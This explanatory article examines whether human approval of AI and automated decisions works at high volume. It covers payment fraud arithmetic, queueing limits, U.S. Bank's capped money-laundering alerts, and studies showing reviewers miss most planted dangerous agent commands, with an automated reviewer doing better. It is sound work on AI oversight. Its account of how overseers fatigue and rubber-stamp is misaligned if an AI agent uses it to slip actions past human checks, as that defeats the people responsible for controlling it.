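# Is human review enough for AI systems that process very large transaction volumes?

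## What human review of automated decisions means, and who doubts it

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks what a computer system decides, before or after the decision takes effect. Banks, insurers and public agencies use it as a safeguard on systems that approve payments, flag suspicious transfers or settle claims. Companies have since extended it to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with many steps, such as paying a supplier or upgrading a database, with little human instruction. The practice has wide support, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. By 2026, though, executives at several firms with very large volumes of decisions were saying publicly that a person cannot approve each output, or cannot do it well for long.

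### One card payment, from request to approval

A *transaction* is a single item that a system decides or acts on, such as a shopper's card payment request, an insurance claim, a trade or an agent's command. A system's *throughput* is the number of transactions it handles in a given time.

The shop's terminal sends the amount, the merchant's identity and the card details through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's system first checks basic facts, such as whether the account is open and has enough money. A statistical model then scores the payment for its resemblance to past fraud. If the score is above a set *threshold*, the system may refuse the payment or raise an *alert*, which marks the transaction for attention. Otherwise, it approves the payment and the shopper leaves with the goods. All of this happens while the shopper waits. Instant transfers between bank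 accounts leave even less time. Dixon (2025), a consultant at Nacha, the organisation that governs the main US network for bank transfers, describes systems that verify, risk-assess and clear them in milliseconds. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, it may not find out until the cardholder disputes it weeks later.

A *hard block* is a refusal that the person entering the transaction cannot override, such as when an account is closed. A *soft block* is a warning that they can override. For example, a banking app may show that the payee's name does not match the account and still let the customer go ahead. A bank can also add an *automated reviewer*, a second model or program that approves or blocks what the first system proposes.

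Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The *base rate*, the share of all transactions that are bad, is 0.1%. If the system flags 70 of the 100 frauds, its *catch rate* is 70% and its *miss rate* is 30%. If it also flags 500 of the 99,900 honest payments, its *false positive rate* is about 0.5%. Although that rate is low, roughly seven in eight alerts concern an honest customer. The other 30 frauds raise no alert, so staff who review only alerts will not find them unless customers complain. Staff may find some of them by also checking an *audit sample*, a random selection from all transactions, flagged or not.

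### Approving, monitoring and steering

In *human-in-the-loop validation*, a person approves or rejects individual outputs before they take effect. For example, an analyst has to release a flagged transfer before it leaves the bank. In *human-on-the-loop* oversight, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes an approver from a monitor by their causal role in the decision. The process produces no decision without the approver's contribution. With a monitor, it runs to its end by default, and the monitor can only prevent, change or override the result. The difference can look small, as it does between two neighbouring steps the paper takes from an older scale of automation. At one step, the computer acts if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If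 a bank's analyst is at lunch, a transfer waits under the approval rule but goes through under the veto rule when the time runs out.

*Steering* means that people set a system's aim, rules, thresholds and limits, and change them in response to results. A fraud team steers when it lowers the threshold after a month of heavy losses. Baum and Laux count this kind of advance control as a further, "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, but only if people can revise the limits during the system's life. Otherwise, they treat a limit as just a design choice. One of their examples is a car whose emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can still adjust how sensitive it is. An ordinary card payment is much like this, because the system decides too fast for a person to step in, but people can still adjust its thresholds.

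Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call approval "in the loop", monitoring "on the loop" and steering "over the loop". Approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under high throughput it degrades into rubber-stamping. Monitoring keeps the system fast but relies on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Steering works at any volume, but people who look at totals find out late about harm to an individual. They advise combining the roles according to the stakes, with approval only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. They think that approving each action is impossible for agents that plan and act over a long task, and that monitoring these agents is also difficult because an unusual action isn't necessarily harmful.

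A firm can therefore have a person in the loop and still have no oversight. Even if every payment needs an analyst's approval, an analyst who clicks "approve" on everything doesn't improve any of them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from Baum and Laux's scheme that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

### Three meanings of "enough"

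Asking whether human review is enough may mean asking whether it catches errors. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and warns that simply adding a person does not ensure this. That impact can be measured. If reviewers correctly reject 60 of the 70 flagged frauds in the example above, the system and the reviewers together catch 60% of all fraud, and reviewing the alerts more carefully could never raise that figure above 70%.

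A compliance officer may instead be asking whether the review satisfies the law. European data protection law restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the official guidance that a firm cannot escape the restriction by "fabricating human involvement", so token approval fails this test too. But the legal test is whether the reviewer has real influence on the decision, and a reviewer who does can still miss most of the fraud.

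The last sense of human review concerns whether it makes someone answerable. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an invented case in which a lender's agent proposes account freezes and a human reviews about 300 proposals a day. If the freezes turn out to be discriminatory, they argue, the reviewer's approval does not move responsibility away from the lender. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person whom a firm places in the chain to absorb blame, but who lacks the authority or information to prevent the failure. They offer this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's owner and its reviewer. The EDPS likewise holds that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability.

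A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A bank could name an executive who is accountable for every automated refusal but have nobody review the refusals. It could also catch nearly all fraud with automatic limits and still owe a refused customer a human decision. Much of the public argument in 2026 is hard to follow because the speakers do not say which kind of "enough" they mean.

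### The doubts of 2026

*How to run a company when the AI agents vastly outnumber the humans* (Oreskovic, 2026), a Fortune report on a conference in June, includes three of the clearest statements. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the online betting company DraftKings, said that the company already deals with trillions of transactions and that agents communicating directly with other agents will add more. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," he said. This is a strong argument against having people approve each output. It is much weaker against monitoring or steering, where the number of people need not grow with the number of transactions. Maybury's own remedy, governance "that can scale", is a form of steering.

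Anthony Moisant, chief information and security officer at the jobs site Indeed, described a similar problem of scale, with 645 million job seekers and 3.5 million employers. His answer is to constantly test the processes that involve AI and compare their results with the desired outcomes. People then check the system as a whole rather than single outputs. To do this, a firm needs a clear statement of the desired outcome and a way to observe it, and it may not have either. A card issuer can use disputed payments as a rough measure, though disputes arrive late. The choice is less obvious for a jobs site, because a system could do well on one of more applications, more interviews and better hires, and badly on another. Good totals can also hide a badly treated group, a weakness that Darapaneni and colleagues see in oversight by aggregates.

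Diya Jolly, chief product and technology officer at the accounting software firm Xero, would decide by the type of question. She would let an agent "go pretty far" where the outcome is deterministic, so that a firm can easily test and measure it, but she finds it really hard to take the human out where the decision involves judgment. Her rule is sensible and probably the most usable of the three, but a single transaction often involves both kinds of decision. When a customer pays by card, the bank can check immediately whether the account holds enough money. Whether the rightful cardholder is making the payment also has a definite answer, but the bank does not know it yet and has to act on a probability. A firm that applies Jolly's test needs to ask when the answer can be checked, and whether anyone can still reverse the transaction by then.

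Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, raises an objection that would apply even if a firm could hire enough reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, which relays an interview with The Register, he expects people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. He attributes this decline to normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad follows, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. When the problem is as rare as card fraud, nearly every careless approval will be harmless, so reviewers get little warning that their standard has slipped.

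Brandwine relies on experience and analogy and gives no catch rates; experiments on reviewers are a better test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) have a different aim but support his view. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they review research on automation and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who keep approving an agent's prompts stop paying close attention, and with long use of automation they also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

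The two sides disagree about the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate points of friction and interfaces that help an overseer regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and maintain their expertise. Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted on behalf of. If an agent's script brings a service down, the employee who put the agent to work is accountable, even if they didn't approve the step.

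This proposal identifies who is responsible, but it helps prevent outages only to the extent that people deploy agents more carefully when they expect to answer for them. To prevent outages, Amazon relies on layered limits: fixed prohibitions on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that naming a manager as responsible does not provide meaningful control if the manager neither understands the system nor can change it. If the employee in Amazon's logs lacked that understanding or authority, the deployer would simply have replaced the reviewer as the crumple zone.

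The positions of Google, Microsoft and IBM vary more than The Next Web suggests when it presents them as agreeing with Amazon, though none of the three proposed doing without people. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described cyber defence led by AI and overseen by humans, which is monitoring. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued for building a company's accumulated judgment into systems that improve with use. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

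### Why payment firms keep human approval

Payment firms have been more reluctant to give up human approval, partly because a single mistake can do serious damage. At a panel described in Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), Jagdeep Sahota of the consultancy Luminary Advisors would not yet let a model decide on its own to move money. Sahota said that one delayed payroll or misdirected payment could bring enough bad publicity to hurt a company's share price and reputation. Chetan Cariappa of the banking software firm Intellect Design Arena added that a bank cannot win back trust once it has lost it. An average error rate is a poor guide to losses of this kind, because a system could make fewer mistakes than the people who did the work before it and still make one that draws such publicity.

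Another reason for human review is that the data lack context. According to *Better Technology Alone Won’t Give Software the Final Say* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, merchants with similar data can carry quite different payment exposures. Maverick Payments, which sets up merchants to accept cards, lets AI take on low-risk accounts with predictable profiles and leaves the exceptions to its underwriters. Tim Joslyn of the card-processing firm Paymentology makes a related point in PYMNTS's *Paymentology Says AI Agents Must Earn the Right to Move Money* (2026), saying it is becoming clear that humans in the financial system did more than press "confirm". For example, a clerk who confirms a supplier's invoice may also notice that the same invoice came last week.

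Human approval also separates powers. Companies traditionally have different people order goods, accept the invoice and release the money, so that no one can commit fraud alone. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payment systems can put all of those controls under one identity. A human approver at the last step restores some of the separation, even if that person is no better than the agent at judging an invoice.

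These firms still have people approve exceptions, though. PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* (2026) reports that Tungsten Automation, which sells software for paying suppliers, expects routine payments to go through automatically, while large amounts and unusual geographies can still warrant review. PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026) reports that Matt Pearce of i2c, whose systems run card accounts for banks, expects people to review high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years. His forecast is about confidence in the technology. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, Joslyn describes how a firm might build such confidence. In "shadow mode", an agent receives the information an employee would have and records what it would decide, without executing anything. The firm compares those proposals with the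 employee's decisions and with what happened later, and then grants permission for particular actions, amounts and counterparties.

So the payment firms and the doubters disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both would let routine transactions through without human review, and Jolly separates checkable answers from judgment much as Maverick separates predictable accounts from exceptions. Whether exceptions need human review is also unsettled. Cariappa ranked exception handling high among the things AI already does well in payments, because so many investigations follow a repeatable pattern.

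### Who gains from removing the checkpoint

Companies that sell automation benefit when customers stop paying people to approve its output. Amazon, for example, sells a developer agent, a security agent and an AI recruiter that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Companies also sponsor the case for caution. PYMNTS produced its November report with Maverick, Tungsten, i2c and Paymentology, which all sell to banks and businesses that want reassurance about control.

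These interests are a reason to ask for figures, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. Maybury's argument is arithmetic, which a customer can redo with its own volumes and staff. Mitchell and colleagues support Brandwine's claim about attention, but they want more help for overseers rather than fewer overseers. The commercial interest matters most in the step from "repeated approval becomes poor approval" to "remove the approval". A firm that accepts the first claim could instead send its reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases or redesign their work, but an automation vendor has less reason to recommend either.

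## Work out how many decisions people can review

To check Zach Maybury's arithmetic, a firm needs to know how many transactions its system handles, what share the system flags, how long each review takes and how many hours a day a reviewer can spend reviewing.

### A processor with 10 million payments a day

Take an invented payment processor that handles 10 million payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good payments. Each day then looks like this:

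| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Good | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| All payments | 58,950 | 9,941,050 | 10,000,000 |

The model raises 58,950 alerts a day, and about 15% of them are fraud. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts, at five minutes each, can check 72, so checking them all takes about 819 reviewers a day. Payments continue through the weekend, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the processor needs to employ almost 1,150 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

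Looking at every payment would take many more reviewers, even at ten seconds each. A reviewer would get through 2,160 payments a day, and the processor would need about 4,630 reviewers. At five minutes a payment, it would need nearly 139,000.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the model wrongly flagged 0.6% of good payments instead of 0.5%, it would raise 9,990 more alerts a day, and the processor would need another 139 reviewers. Doubling the amount of fraud would add only about 15% to the alerts, because most alerts would still concern honest customers.

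The five minutes is also a choice. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check AI output, and they assume that the chance of an error surviving a check of length *r* is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error with no check, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of checking removes, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. On this assumption, the first minute of a check removes more errors than the fifth. The processor could cut its checks to three minutes and need only 492 reviewers, but it can't tell how many more errors they would miss until it has measured its own reviewers.

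### The frauds that no reviewer sees

Suppose the 819 reviewers never make a mistake. They release all 49,950 good payments that the model flagged, which helps honest customers a lot, and stop all 9,000 frauds it flagged. But as in the earlier card example, the catch rate can't rise above the model's own, here 90%, so the 1,000 frauds the model missed still go through.

Those 1,000 frauds are among 9.9 million passed payments, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who checked 72 passed payments a day at random would see one fraud about every 138 working days, compared with about 11 a day when reviewing alerts. Reviewers can use random checks to estimate how much fraud the model misses, but these checks stop almost none of it.

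The processor could instead lower its threshold so that the model flags more payments. If the model then catches 95% of fraud but wrongly flags 2% of good payments, it raises 209,300 alerts, which take about 2,907 reviewers. The extra 2,088 people stop at most 500 more frauds a day, reviewing about 300 more alerts for each one. The figures would differ between models, but returns usually diminish this way because lower-scoring payments are less likely to be fraudulent.

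Missed fraud also creates work for reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo include both review and any later correction in the human time an AI-handled task takes. If each of the 1,000 missed frauds leads to a dispute that takes the same team an hour, the team needs 167 more reviewers than a plan that counts only alerts would include.

### Why queues grow as reviewers near full load

A team of 819 reviewers would keep up only if alerts arrived at even intervals and every check took exactly five minutes. In practice, alerts bunch together, and a reviewer who is idle at 10:00 can't use that time on alerts that arrive at 10:30.

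Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average time that an item waits before anyone starts on it. For a single reviewer it is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

where *m* is the average length of a check and ρ is the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that the work would fill. The term c² measures how much checks vary in length: it is their variance divided by the square of their average. If *m* is five minutes and c² is 1, a common textbook assumption, the waits are:

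| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

At 100% the formula gives no finite answer, and the queue keeps growing.

Uneven review times make waits even longer. If 95 alerts in every 100 take two minutes and the other five take 62 minutes each, the average is still five minutes, but waits are almost four times as long as in the table. For this reason, Bartolucci and Vivo warn against judging an AI tool by average handling time. A tool that speeds up the typical case can still lengthen the queue if a few of its errors come back and take a long time to fix.

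The table is too gloomy about a large team, though. When many reviewers share one queue, an alert waits only if all of them are busy at once. Call centres and hospitals have the same problem, and van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review the mathematics of it. Their staffing rule is

s = R + β√R

where R is the average number of reviewers that the work keeps busy, *s* is the number to have on duty, and β sets how much spare capacity to buy.

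Spread evenly over 24 hours, the processor's alerts keep about 205 reviewers busy at any moment. With β set to 1, the rule adds 14 more, for 219 on duty. Covering 219 seats around the clock takes 876 six-hour shifts a day instead of 819, an increase of 7%. With this staffing, only about 22% of alerts wait, and the average wait is about five seconds. A lone reviewer who was also busy about 93% of the time would leave alerts waiting for more than an hour. A processor that split its team into small groups by product or language would lose part of the advantage of a large team.

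So queueing is a weak objection to a large, well-run team on a normal day, but the team's small reserve does not cover a surge. If alerts run 10% above normal, a team with 219 seats falls behind by about 1,770 alerts a day until the surge ends or help arrives. Surges can be far larger. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

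Reviewers under this kind of pressure may check less instead of letting the queue grow. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the rational response is to open only the riskier items, let more of the others through, and spend less time on each item opened. This result is derived from the model, not observed in real reviewers, but some evidence points in the same direction. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A manager who tracked only the length of the queue would not notice this decline in quality.

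### Why an instant payment cannot wait

Even with no backlog, people cannot review a payment before it goes through if the review takes longer than the payment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payee's bank to make an instant euro transfer available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. If the payer's bank has no confirmation by then, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to accept instant transfers since January 2025 and offer to send them since October 2025.

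A five-minute check takes thirty times as long as the limit for the whole transfer. Adding reviewers would shorten the queue, but each check would still take too long. If all 10 million of the processor's payments were instant, the software would have to decide all 58,950 alerts by itself. If it refused every flagged payment, 49,950 legitimate payments would fail every day, and a reviewer could only clear the customer to try again.

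EU lawmakers had already met this problem with sanctions screening. Many banks checked the payer and payee of each transfer against lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen, which produced a very large number of alerts, most of them false. According to the regulation's preamble, banks could not check flagged instant transfers in time and so rejected them. The new rules end that screening for instant euro transfers. Banks must instead check their own customers against the lists at least once a day, and again as soon as new sanctions take effect.

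That solution works because a bank can check whether a person is on a sanctions list before any payment starts. Fraud usually has to be detected in the individual payment, because a customer who passed every check this morning can have their account taken over this afternoon. The processor can do some work in advance, such as reviewing accounts that show signs of misuse, but it still has to decide about each payment within seconds. The regulation also leaves banks' duties on money laundering in place.

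### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

Monitoring for money laundering allows more time, because investigators usually review transactions that have already gone through. A bank that falls behind can therefore leave alerts unread without customers complaining. US banks must still file a suspicious activity report when they know or suspect that a transaction involves illegal funds, or when it has no apparent lawful purpose.

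U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts from its monitoring software for years, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. More detail comes from a statement of facts that the bank's parent company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice. The software included a tool that scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set a fixed number of alerts a month for this tool instead of investigating every transaction above a chosen level of risk, and it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009 while the bank grew. It also ran 22 rules, called queries, that searched for particular warning signs, and it capped the six that produced the most alerts.

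The caps matched the bank's staffing, which was 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period and still only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts reviewed depended increasingly on staffing levels and added, "This is a risk item." Another rule blocked new query alerts on an account for 90 days after its last one, however suspicious the account's activity looked. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule alone had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

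In June 2013, wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts, although that count may include duplicates. The bank reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers, or less than 0.2%. Thirty investigators working six hours a day could have given each customer about four minutes if they did nothing else all month. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it is hardly enough to trace where someone's money came from. The bank used a "triage" process to choose which wire alerts to investigate, but had no written procedure for it until a regulator asked in 2014.

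The bank also knew roughly what it was missing, because it had been doing *below-threshold testing* since at least 2007. In these tests, investigators sample cases that fell just short of raising an alert and examine them as if they had raised one. The threshold is probably low enough if almost none turn out to be suspicious, but the bank should lower it if many do.

According to FinCEN, the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. An employee quoted in the Justice Department's document put the averages at 30% to 80% for the four queries that the bank tested. A 2009 memo reported that 17 of 47 tested items had led to reports, which it gave as 26%, though it is 36%. These rates are high for cases that the bank had decided not to look at.

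The tests covered only cases close to the cutoff, where suspicious activity is likely to be most common, so they do not show that half of all the unread alerts were reportable. When the bank later reviewed several six-month periods, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, or about one for every eleven alerts. That review also covered failings other than the caps, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, one report for every eleven alerts was well worth an investigator's time, and the late reports covered more than $700 million of transactions.

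In April 2012 the bank ended the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this reason admitted that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. According to the Justice Department, the bank ended the tests mainly because they kept revealing suspicious activity that it did not have the staff to deal with.

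A new head of anti-money-laundering ordered an end to the fixed limit on the scoring tool. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with a score threshold, but staff chose a threshold that would reproduce the old limit, and the tool kept raising about 500 alerts a month. An auditor who asked only whether the bank used a threshold could have mistaken this for the risk-based method that regulators wanted. To find the problem, the auditor would also have had to ask how staff chose the threshold and what scored just below it.

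### Oversight saturation in systems of many agents

Firms that use AI agents can reach the same point faster. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents act faster and on a greater scale than their human overseers can follow. The reviewers' load grows with the number of agents as well as the number of customers. Reviewers then start approving decisions carelessly, as Eric Brandwine warned, sometimes long before any visible failure.

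If the invented processor has three agents work on each of its 1,000 daily disputes, and each agent takes ten actions per dispute, people must approve 30,000 actions a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action approves 720 a day, so the processor needs 42 reviewers. Adding a fourth agent to check the other three, which also takes ten actions per dispute, raises that to 56 for the same number of disputes. Each approval may also take longer because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the reasons for a decision can be scattered across several agents' logs.

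One proposal is for a firm to set a maximum load for each reviewer and track signs of strain, such as how long approvals have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the firm would have to slow the system, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

The Australian proposal and U.S. Bank's cap both tie the work to the staff available, but they handle the excess differently. At U.S. Bank, the excess transactions went through and nobody read the alerts. Under the Australian proposal, the agents wait. Work stops getting done, so managers can see the overload and have a reason to fix it. The report is a framework and does not measure how often saturation occurs or how well the limits work. The method also requires work that can be delayed, so it would suit disputes, which can usually wait an hour, but not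 instant payments.

### Can a bank simply hire more reviewers?

U.S. Bank eventually increased its capacity to review alerts. After 2015 it spent more than $200 million on software, technology and staff, and by 2018 it employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, up from about 30. Announcing a $185 million penalty, FinCEN's director said that the bank had chosen to cap its alerts "rather than to increase capacity". The bank had been short of investigators because it chose not to spend more on them, and it had turned down requests for better pay while competitors poached its staff.

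Naito's basic condition for human review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito rejects hiring as a general way to meet this condition, because hiring tends to add a similar number of people each year, while the load can grow by a percentage and so compound. If the load grows by 30% a year, it would offset a one-off doubling of capacity in only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load in 11.4 years.

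Naito's mathematics is right, but it applies less well to a payment processor than to the patent offices, courts and journals Naito has in mind. A patent office can't count on getting more examiners whenever applications rise, but a processor earns a fee on each payment, so its budget for reviewers can grow at the same rate as its payments. Naito shows that review capacity never runs out if it grows at least as fast as the load. The argument is stronger against human review of AI agents' actions, because a firm can multiply those actions without earning more.

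The processor's cost depends on what it wants the reviewers to do. If each reviewer costs $60,000 a year, the team that checks alerts costs about $69 million a year, or just under two cents a payment. That is less than $4 for every wrongly flagged payment the team could release, which many processors would pay to keep a customer. Having reviewers look at every payment for ten seconds would cost about $389 million a year. Even if they spotted all 1,000 missed frauds a day, which is very unlikely at that speed, each fraud would cost more than $1,000 to find.

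Lowering the threshold falls in between, and below-threshold testing can show whether it is worth the money. At U.S. Bank, an additional investigator would have found something to report in about half the cases just below the threshold. At the invented processor, an additional reviewer would take about four days, at a cost of about $960, to stop one more fraud. If the average fraud there is a $200 card purchase, the processor would lose money on every reviewer it added.

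## Measure how many errors reviewers catch

The staffing calculations for the hypothetical processor assumed that reviewers recognise every fraud they look at. A firm can test that assumption by giving reviewers items it already knows the answers to. Researchers have done this with radiologists and with people using coding agents, who caught between 14% and 88% of what the researchers planted.

### One dangerous command in each session

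The largest recent test used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for approval before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the results. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

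The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for people like them is probably between 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
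|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the automated reviewer blocked alone. A firm that adds human review after a good automated check can't assume that the person will catch what the check misses.

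The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much like the decline Eric Brandwine described from experience. Tiredness and habit may not explain all of it. Testers who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of those who reached 50.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though they reject its plans far more often. Anthropic suspects that many of them approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was known in advance.

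The test has other weaknesses. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer might read more carefully when a mistake could destroy a week's work. Anthropic also sells the alternative, and it published the figures to explain why it was making automated review the default. It does not say how many safe commands the automated reviewer blocked in the same test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to another workplace, but they do much less to weaken the broader finding that people miss most dangerous commands in a stream of routine prompts, since 910 paid professionals approved a dangerous command.

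### Doctors with an aid that was failing

Specialists who study each case might catch more errors than people who interrupt other work to approve a command in a second. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine). They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI aid.

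The researchers told the participants that the aid had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but they had actually set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

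The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. While the aid was good, they did worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Once it deteriorated, they did better than the aid but worse than people judging without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the aid had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked about changes.

Half of the participants had to record their own judgment before they saw the aid's answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing* that is often proposed to keep reviewers engaged. It did not help overall, and in the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the aid's answer first. Their initial judgments were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they must have given up right answers after seeing wrong advice. Their self-confidence had fallen sooner than their trust in the aid.

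A real system would rarely go from 90% right to completely wrong within 40 cases. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, and the last one combined two faults, so the trial can't show which fault mattered more. Based on this trial, Mark Neely, a consultant on AI governance, expects that a credit officer or claims assessor approving an agent's output fifty times a day would do no better (*A human in the loop is not a control*, 2026). They could do better or worse than the trial's reviewers. A claims assessor sees far more than 40 outputs from the same system and may learn where it goes wrong, but a gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

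### Checks that could not reveal the error

Some reviewers miss errors even when they check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

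Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but often this checking could not have exposed the fault.

One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who reran the supplied example, or tried a cancelled charge, could get the right total and move on. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose a fault 35 times, and five times they looked at it without realising what it meant.

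A manager who counted each reviewer's checks would therefore learn little about the errors they caught. The time spent on each task is more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the fault, so the difference in checking time was smaller than these averages suggest.

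The catch rate also varied widely by fault, from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the refund error. It rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown participants their earlier results, though practice could account for some of that rise. Participants' confidence hardly changed between the two sets of tasks, so a firm can't use reviewers' confidence in place of a test.

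### Automation bias, vigilance and rare targets

Psychologists found the same weaknesses in human monitors long before coding agents existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not raise it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the system even though other information contradicts it.

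Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students who flew a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended the wrong action, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

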